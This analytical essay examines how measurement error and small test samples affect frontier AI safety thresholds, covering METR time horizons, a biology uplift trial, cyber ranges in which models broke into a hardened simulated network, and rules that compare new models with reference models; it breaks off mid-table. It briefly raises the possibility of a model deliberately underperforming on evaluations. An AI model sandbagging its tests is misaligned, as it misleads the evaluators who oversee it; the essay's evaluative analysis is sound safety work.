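Because there were too few long tasks, Kinniment and colleagues built more for their update of November 20, 2026. Horizons kept growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

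That is about 110 days, compared with the 109 days METR had found for models since 2024 on its original suite and the 89 days on Time Horizon 1.1. Each figure covers a different range of models, so not all of the variation is error. Still, the variation suggests that new tasks can change the recent doubling time by about a fifth, roughly twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times. Cunningham's warning also applies more strongly to the newest part of the trend, because the lengths of the added tasks are estimates.

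The update also covers work that a program can't score. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded them and considered none useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two grades on a rough scale can show improvement but not a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

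The trend may be steeper on checkable tasks than elsewhere. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scoring, and Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can serve as training material. To avoid overstating performance on real work, METR's gradable tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones developers train on, and he thinks this would be hard to achieve. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability, and the three that had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It did not find the same speedup on a version of WeirdML in which models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little for a strong test.

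Naam (2026) challenges the trend more sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their own staff's work. Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. If the ratio stayed at 33, the benchmark would be wrong about the level of capability but not its growth rate. That ratio is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If so, the benchmark trend is too steep for this kind of work, and a fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem. Four months of data from one company can't establish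 a growth rate, and some of the gap may come from converting index scores into hours. Still, the results on judgment also suggest that the benchmark trend overstates progress on real work.

METR's doubling time does not measure how fast models are improving at choosing a research direction or deciding which results to trust. Both are part of AI research, so this is a serious limitation for a threshold on automated AI research.

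### The choice of starting year

Even on checkable tasks, the doubling time depends on which models the trend includes. METR's confidence interval for the long-run doubling time on its original suite was 162 to 223 days. The doubling times it found on Time Horizon 1.1 for models since 2023 and since 2024 are both below that range. An unlucky draw of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. Growth has probably not been constant, so an analyst has to decide how much of the earlier data still applies.

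The next table shows how much that decision would have changed a forecast for Astra. Each forecast starts from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Opus 4.5 and extends one of the trends over the 283 days to Astra's release on September 3, 2026.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon expected at Astra's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14.5 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
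| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the shortest trend came closest. The comparison is rough, because METR measured Astra and Opus 4.5 on different tasks, but the slowest trend was too low by a factor of almost three.

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reasoned that the long-run trend implied a best time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours and put the 80th percentile at about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, and in early March Cotra wrote that the forecasts already seemed much too conservative. By September, with almost four months of the year left, Astra's horizon was roughly at the forecast's 80th percentile.

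The same acceleration made the paper's forecast for a horizon of one working month (167 hours) outdated. A 40-hour horizon is 2.1 doublings short of that, so models would reach it in October 2027 even if growth slowed back to one doubling every 196 days.

### Four curves that fit equally well

A doubling time assumes steady exponential growth. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested that assumption with a Bayesian item response theory model in which ability followed one of four curves over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic curve to growth that keeps accelerating. A power law can bend either way, and an S-curve eventually levels off.

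On the Time Horizon 1.1 data, all four predicted left-out results about equally well. Their forecasts, at 50% success, were very different:

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon (95% credible interval) | 125-year horizon (95% credible interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
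| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

(The level of 125 years comes from a well-known forecasting model of when AI will automate programming.)

The three curves without a ceiling predict dates that differ by ten months for the nearer level and by two and a half years for the more distant one. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data did not affect the estimate of that date. A growth rate that describes the past accurately may therefore predict the future poorly, even if every measurement behind it is right.

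METR staff replied that Moss had left out models from before Time Horizon 1.1. They expected a straight line, or a power law that bends slightly upward, to fit the whole period since 2019 best. When Moss added the older models, the four fits came out even closer together, and none of the smooth curves fit the change of pace around 2024 well. The reply was reasonable, but older data can't do much to settle which curve growth will follow next. As an example of how much this matters, Kwa notes that one setting in the AI Futures timelines model, for how sharply growth accelerates, can move the date of the first automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

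### Whether every doubling is the same step

Moss assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve that contradicts this, because it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could make progress appear to accelerate. If models improved at a steady rate, their horizons would grow at an ordinary pace up to 2 minutes, faster through the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, and more slowly again after that. Real models passed through that stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of nearly an hour. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 therefore include the stretch where the same improvement in a model lengthens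 its horizon most.

But it can't be the whole explanation, because horizons have kept growing quickly well beyond the flat stretch, where difficulty does rise with length as far as the curve reaches. GPT-5 already had a horizon of 214 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Astra's horizon of 40 hours is about 3.5 doublings longer and came 392 days later, which works out to one doubling every 112 days.

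Lewis makes a more general objection that applies to any slope on any capability scale. Measuring rates of change requires an *interval scale*, on which each additional unit represents the same increase. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, but Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is one. If the data support only rankings, questions such as whether progress is accelerating have no clear answer.

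The size of an advance depends on whether hours or doublings are the right unit for the time horizon, which rose from 5.3 hours with Opus 4.5 to 12 with Opus 4.6. In hours, that was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress put together, but in doublings it was a little over one step after a dozen or more since GPT-2. Lewis regards the exponential chart of time horizons and the nearly straight chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

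Lewis also doubts that the two charts confirm each other when both show faster progress from 2024. Benchmark makers aim their tests at what current models can almost do. Kwa writes that METR, for example, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. If benchmark makers shift toward tests that separate models more finely, the same improvement produces a larger rise in scores. An index can correct for this only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts.

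Part of this objection does not affect time horizons. Hours of human work are a real unit, so the claim that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months can be true whether or not each doubling is an equal gain in capability. And if an evaluator replaces hours with any other measure that keeps models in the same order, and converts the threshold to that measure, the same model still crosses the threshold on the same day.

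The forecast of that date does depend on the scale, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Choosing a scale for extending the trend amounts to choosing one of Moss's growth curves, and there is no independent way to know on which scale progress is steady. Lewis's objection is most damaging to claims that compare rates, such as METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before (with an interval of 1.3 to 3). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, connects this estimate to progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. "Twice as fast" makes sense only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at both times.

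### From a growth rate to a crossing date

An error cancels in the slope if it multiplies every horizon by the same factor, as when METR's professionals are uniformly slower than the people a policy has in mind. An error that grows with task length changes the slope. So does a test format that suits each new generation of models better than the last. A policy with a threshold in hours, however, needs a date or a yes-or-no answer, and neither can come from the slope alone. If the best model has a horizon *h*, the threshold is *T* and the doubling time is *D*, the time left is

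*D* × log₂(*T*/*h*)

The level *h* is in the formula, along with any error in it.

If Astra is at 40 hours in early September 2026 and the doubling time is 3.6 months, models would reach one working month in April 2027 and 125 working years in June 2030. The table shows how much those dates change if one of the inputs is wrong.

| If, in truth, | One working month | 125 working years |
| --- | --- | --- |
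| every horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 4.3 months later | 4.3 months later |
| the doubling time is 10% longer | 0.7 months later | 4.5 months later |
| growth returns to one doubling every 196 days | 5.9 months later | 3 years later |

A factor-of-2.3 error in the level matters as much as a 10% error in the doubling time when the threshold is about 12 doublings away, or roughly 4,000 times the current horizon. For much nearer thresholds, the error in the level matters more, unless the growth rate changes.

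Moss calculated horizons at 80% success in two ways, for a task of typical difficulty for its length and for a randomly chosen task of that length. A few very hard tasks lower the second figure. For a recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, the results were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR staff disputed the 5-minute figure, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model whose 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. METR staff also objected to Moss's claim that METR's method measures performance on typical tasks, and Moss withdrew it.

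So competent analysts of largely the same data disagreed about a level by a factor of about 20, but Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months was almost identical to METR's. Moss put the effect on forecasts at no more than about a year. That is roughly right for the accelerating curves, but with steady exponential growth, the date for a one-month horizon at 80% success moves from February 2029 to October 2030. This 20-month delay is about what we would expect from a factor of 22 at 4.3 months per doubling.

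The meaning of the threshold *T* can also be unclear. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could do a three-year project entirely alone or with the usual feedback from a manager. He sees no right answer, because none of the tasks involves interacting with a person. Two developers could therefore agree on the growth rate and adopt the same one-month threshold but mean different capabilities by it.

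Even when the threshold is clear, a four-month error in the forecast date can span more than one model release. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

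## Biological and cyber thresholds, where tests are few

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not state their weapons and cyber thresholds in hours, and most of the tests behind those thresholds have no time scale. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates time horizons for narrow hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute then found that two newer models substantially exceeded both trends. But a horizon on narrow tasks doesn't show whether a model can invent a new attack on a well-defended network, which is one of the two abilities that make a model Critical under OpenAI's framework.

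A time scale would be even harder to apply in biology. The model mostly advises a person who does the physical work, so success depends on the person as well as the model.

### What each kind of test samples

The cheapest tests are question sets. Evaluators ask a model about, say, why a laboratory procedure failed, and compare its score with experts' scores. These sets can contain hundreds of questions. With a sample of 300 independent questions and a score near 50%, the 95% interval extends about six percentage points either side. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the best models already outperform experts on several such biology tests. For large question sets, sampling error therefore matters less than whether good answers lead to successful laboratory work.

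The cyber equivalents are small practical tasks, and evaluators have fewer of them. The institute had 95 in four tiers of difficulty in spring 2026, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. If about a quarter of the 95 tasks are expert-level, the interval around each figure extends about 18 points on either side. The choice of tasks can matter more than their number. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench but scored 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

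Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can carry an attack through many steps. In spring 2026 the institute's ranges included The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed the industrial range. The ten attempts give some indication of how much the result depends on chance, but because they all took place on one network, they are a sample of one for judging how the model would do on others.

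In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful that help is. The sample, which consists of the experts and the problems they think of, can be tiny. *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that two chemical weapons experts examined Mythos Preview and found it useful but not capable of new insights.

Controlled trials most directly measure how much a model helps people. Researchers give a randomly chosen group access to the model and compare their success with that of people without it. Both the people and the laboratory tasks in such a trial are samples, and there are usually far fewer tasks than people.

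*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends different tests for different parts of a biological threshold. Expert red-teaming would test whether a model can come up with ideas for weapons, and controlled trials would test whether it can help non-experts fix failing procedures. The paper concludes that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evaluations would.

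### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

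Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

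Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. But only 6.6% of the group without AI succeeded. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 440 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling.

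If models nearly doubled the share of novices who could produce a virus, many people would call that help significant.

Other results in the trial lean toward a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, they pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

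Hong and colleagues suggest that the evidence probably rules out effects larger than 2.6-fold. But that estimate is for tasks in general, and the statistical model estimates how much the benefit varies from task to task using only five tasks. A thousand more participants would have improved the estimate for each of those five but added hardly any information about other tasks.

The choice of tasks also limits how much the trial can inform a decision about a threshold. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and the DNA task was easier than its real equivalent. The trial understates models' effect if they help most with planning and organization, but overstates how much they would help with the whole undertaking if the omitted steps depend mainly on money and physical skill.

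Some participants also used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved considerably since.

Even a precise result of 1.4 would not have settled the decision, because developers have not agreed on how much help is "significant", as the Frontier Model Forum points out. The trial does show that high scores on question sets are weak evidence of practical help. Any resulting overestimate is probably shared across models, because a question set that gives credit for knowledge novices can't use will make every knowledgeable model look more dangerous than it is.

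### One simulated network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes its hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

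OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in September based on its own tests. The institute believes its results support that rating for both Astra models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) identifies the relevant part of the threshold as the one about new attacks on hardened targets. The institute reports that the models did original security research, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

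A setup error made the test easier than the institute intended by giving the models extra access to internal systems at the start, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

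The models also ran without their cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching for them. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and had some protections switched off. A small network is easier to explore but also offers fewer ways in. Better tools or a larger budget might have improved the models' results, which is one reason the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

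GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all twelve runs, which gives an exact 95% interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate on that network. But Zero Energy is only one hardened network, so the corresponding interval for the share of hardened networks the model could break into is 2.5% to 100%. The 2.5% figure is not a realistic lower bound, because security experts know a good deal about how networks resemble each other. However, that knowledge comes from outside the test, and another hundred runs on Zero Energy would not add to it.

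The setup error is clearly a shared error, since it made the task easier in every run. If it helped all three models equally, it doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. But it makes the size of the Astra models' advantage hard to judge, because all three might have failed on a correctly configured network.

A different evaluator reached a less alarming conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security-testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This distinction is crucial because OpenAI's threshold refers to hardened targets. Both findings can be right, since the evaluators attacked different targets, and a developer that had seen only one of them might have made a different decision.

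The other half of OpenAI's threshold concerns exploits for many critical systems. Zero Energy is weaker evidence on this half because a single simulated company can't contain many independent targets.

### Levels from graded tasks

Pattern Labs has proposed a more systematic way to get from test results to a level. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, begin with the decision that the tests must inform. They then describe who might attack what, identify the abilities that would make a critical difference to the attacker, and decide how much of each ability is dangerous. They design the tests last. They want a threshold that experts can agree on when they see the results, with any arguments about its meaning held before testing starts.

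Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method in which evaluators sort tasks into grades of difficulty, run each task several times and calculate the success rate for each grade. They then draw a curve through these rates, which should fall, or at least not rise, as the tasks get harder. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. This works like a time horizon, except that difficulty is measured by an expert's grade instead of human working time.

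Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the model's measured level depends on the assumptions. The model succeeded on 63% of easy tasks, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the most difficult, which Irregular calls elite. The table gives the level for three choices of success rate.

| Chosen success rate | Where the results cross it | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Between hard and elite | Hard |
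| 35% | Between easy and medium, again between medium and hard, and again between hard and elite | Easy or hard |
| 50% | Between easy and medium | Easy |

At 35% the method gives no single answer, because the model's success rate rises from medium to hard tasks. The model may have been lucky on the hard tasks, or the graders may have misjudged which tasks are difficult for an AI, much as human working time is a poor measure of difficulty for some of METR's tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would show whether the model was lucky on them, but correcting the grades would take more tasks or more models.

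The choice between 10% and 50% moves the level by two grades out of four. The lower rate makes sense for attackers who can try repeatedly and need to succeed only once. It also requires a lot of tasks. If a model's true success rate on independent tasks is *p*, its chance of failing all *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate in a tier is below 10%, an evaluator needs at least 29 independent tasks in that tier, and the model must fail them all. A model with a 10% success rate would have about a 4.7% chance of failing all 29 (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047), and with fewer tasks that chance would exceed 5%. The institute's 95 tasks come to about 24 per tier, fewer than the 29 needed.

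Grades, like scores on a capability index, have no unit. Nobody knows how far "hard" is from "elite", so a developer can't tell from a grade how much warning it has left before a model reaches a threshold.

Most attacks need several abilities, and an attacker can often combine them in more than one way. Under Irregular's method, a model poses a risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one such route. An evaluator can therefore show that the risk is present by finding one complete route, but has to find a missing ability in every route to show that it is absent. Suppose there are ten routes and the evaluator is 95% sure that each is blocked. If the ten judgments are independent, the chance that all are right is only 60%. Overlapping routes would raise that figure, but nobody can calculate it for routes the evaluator has not thought of.

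### Ruling a capability out and showing it is present

The same formula applies to other small tests. The next table gives the highest true success rate at which a model would still have a 5% chance of no successes, assuming independent results.

| Result | Highest success rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| None of 2 experts gets dangerous help | 78% |
| No success on 5 laboratory tasks | 45% |
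| No success on 24 cyber tasks | 12% |
| No correct answer to 300 questions | 1% |

The first row is the most worrying, because developers rely on experts to assess the dangers they understand least. A model that could give real help to three quarters of such experts would still have about a 6% chance of helping neither of the two who tested it.

These figures also depend on whether the testers elicited the model's best performance. When Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, the AI Security Institute found that its performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt. The institute concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks. Thesis9 reports that the institute was just as careful about GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, since the model might have succeeded with more time or different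 prompting.

A success needs no such allowance, as long as the model didn't cheat and the test was realistic. One new attack on a hardened network shows that the model can produce such attacks. But this holds only for thresholds about what a model can do by itself, and a single success shows very little when the threshold is about helping people. Five novices in the trial completed all three central tasks without AI, so a novice who completes them with AI may not have needed it. To show that a model helps, or to rule that out, evaluators have to compare success rates with and without AI, which takes many people.

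Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by requiring stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, both for models that had reached the threshold and for models that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these safeguards. The model's *System card* (2025) reports that Anthropic used about ten kinds of test, including trials with people, expert red-teaming and question sets, and could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic training. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

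The safeguards included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and filters that block certain requests about weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing them because it expected a model to need them soon. Applying the protections unnecessarily would have done limited harm, since the filters covered a narrow range of requests and Anthropic could remove them all if it later found the model to be below the threshold.

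Hong and colleagues began their trial a month later, with Opus 4 among the models. The interval for their result reaches 2.62, which is too high to establish that Opus 4 was far below a threshold for significant help. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would still have had to keep the safeguards, so the result doesn't show that the company was too cautious.

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as past the lower biological threshold. The uncertainty is now about the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty", reasoning that the model could not replace the rare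 experts needed to develop new weapons. Judgments this uncertain would probably not have met the 2025 standard of being sufficiently far below a threshold.

In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. That doubt seems justified, because an expert who gets no dangerous help from a model can describe how it failed but has no scale for measuring how close it came to helping.

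## Triggers that compare one model with another

Experts who can't tell how close a model came to helping with a weapon can often tell whether it was more useful than the previous model. A policy can build on this by acting on the distance between two models. If *L*_new is the level of a new model and *L*_ref is the level of a reference model that someone has already assessed, the trigger is

*L*_new − *L*_ref > *d*

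where *d* is an increase fixed in advance. An error that moves both measured levels equally drops out of the difference, but it would remain if the policy compared *L*_new with a threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists thresholds based on computing power, estimated risk, capabilities and outcomes, but none based on a comparison with another model. Such comparisons appear instead in the rules that accompany the thresholds. These rules determine when a developer tests a model, how much outside scrutiny it gets and sometimes which safeguards it needs.

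### Rules that use a reference model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative capability assessment. A developer can use this method to argue that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is similar to one that specific safeguards have made safe, provided the new model gets similar safeguards. The Forum expects such comparisons to be enough for most models below the frontier.

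If a model is better than every available reference, the Forum's advice depends on how far the model is from a threshold. If it is far below, a modest gain needs no deeper testing, because the model would still be far from the threshold even after allowing for a large measurement error. If it is close, a small gain in score could bring it meaningfully closer to a dangerous level of capability. The method therefore still needs an estimate of the model's capability level, though a rough estimate is often enough.

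Other rules determine when to test again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to fully test a model if it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

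Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has no such number. Anthropic now publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analyzed. In version 3.0, the comparison was with the models in the latest Risk Report, which appears every three to six months. Version 3.4 also includes models analyzed in system cards, which come out with each new model, so the capability level that a new model is compared with can now rise with every release.

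The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) uses comparisons to reduce a developer's obligations. A developer first needs a "safe reference model", which must either have completed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a given risk if it meets three conditions:

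- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- No known difference between the models, such as a new design or weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The developer may then skip testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk and need not give them free access after release. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can rely on that result for the smaller two, provided they have similar safeguards.

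Competitor clauses compare a developer's situation with a rival's. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective. When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI would rewrite the framework, and the clause may not survive.

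Anthropic once promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from inside the company, points out that earlier versions had always warned of such a revision.

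Anthropic now commits to delaying development if necessary in two situations involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Neither commitment applies if a competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards, though Anthropic can still choose to pause.

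### A clear difference between two uncertain levels

Suppose evaluators give an old model and a new one the same 100 independent tasks, once each. The old model passes 50 and the new one passes 62.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model passes | 47 | 3 |
| Old model fails | 15 | 35 |

The 95% interval for the old model's success rate runs from 40% to 60%, and the new model's runs from 52% to 72%. If the developer's indicative threshold is 55%, the test can't show which side of that threshold either model is on.

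The difference is much clearer. The models had the same result on 82 tasks, so the evidence comes from the other 18, of which the new model won 15. If *b* is the number of tasks that only the new model passes, *c* the number that only the old one passes and *n* the total, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

or about 4.1 percentage points. The new model's lead is therefore 12 points, with an interval from 4 to 20. If the evaluators had given each model a different set of 100 tasks and seen the same scores, the interval would have run from about −2 to 26, and they could not have been sure that the new model was better at all.

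### When the comparison fails

Two models must differ on at least six tasks for a comparison to be significant at the usual 5% level, even if the new model does better on all six. With only five such tasks, two equally capable models would produce a result this one-sided 6% of the time. A set of five laboratory tasks, like the one in the trial with novices, could therefore never show a significant difference between two models if each model either passed or failed each task.

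Testing on too few tasks can also make different models look alike, which is the more dangerous mistake when a model can be exempted for being similar to another. If the two models had tied, with nine wins each on the 18 tasks, the interval for the difference would still extend about eight points either way. Narrowing it to two points either way would take about 1,700 independent tasks. A developer that treats "no significant difference" as proof of similarity therefore has a better chance of getting the exemption if it runs a small test.

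The European code avoids that mistake by requiring a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. But its condition on benchmark scores is very strict if taken literally. If two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks and never tie, the new one has only about a one in a thousand chance of not scoring higher on any of them. Developers will therefore often rely on the code's allowance for "minor increases" that do not materially raise the risk, which again requires a judgment about the level of danger.

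The models also need to be tested with the same scaffold, or at least with equally good ones. METR's old and new test software gave GPT-4o time horizons that differed by a factor of 1.5, so a change of software alone could have triggered a rule that required new tests after a 50% increase. The Frontier Model Forum recommends prompting models consistently and comparing them at similar stages of development. It also recommends checking whether a low score reflects a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance.

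Strictly consistent testing can miss new abilities, though. If a new model can operate a computer and the old one can't, a test without a computer won't detect the most important change. The Forum therefore suggests separately assessing new kinds of ability that could matter to an attacker, even in a model that scores lower on ordinary benchmarks.

Saturation also limits what comparisons can show. If the old model passes 97 of the 100 tasks, the new one can beat it on only three, fewer than the six needed. If only the new model reaches the top, as Astra did on ExploitBench, evaluators can see that it is ahead but not by how much. Knowing that it is ahead may be enough to trigger a new test, but it can't show that an increase stayed below a limit.

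### What a comparison inherits

Even a perfect comparison does not reduce uncertainty about how dangerous the reference model itself is. If there is a one-in-five chance that the reference model is over a threshold, an equally capable new model has the same chance of being over it. If a developer has excused ten models from scrutiny by comparing them with that reference, one mistake about the reference undermines all ten decisions.

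The European code is exposed to this problem because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment. If a model loses its status as a reference, the developer relying on it has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped.

A good reply to this objection is that there can be evidence about a reference model that no test of a new model provides. People may have used the reference model for a year, and researchers may have spent that time trying to misuse it. But this evidence usually comes from a model with safeguards, so it supports releasing a similar model with similar safeguards. It doesn't show that the capability would be harmless without them, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

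### Many small steps

If a rule allows small increases without a test, a developer can make a large increase by repeating them. Suppose a policy requires a full test of any model whose time horizon is at least 1.5 times the reference model's. The developer has tested its first model, and each later release has 1.3 times the horizon of the one before. The table gives each release's horizon as a multiple of the reference's, for three choices of reference.

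| Release | Reference: previous model | Reference: last model tested | Reference: first model |
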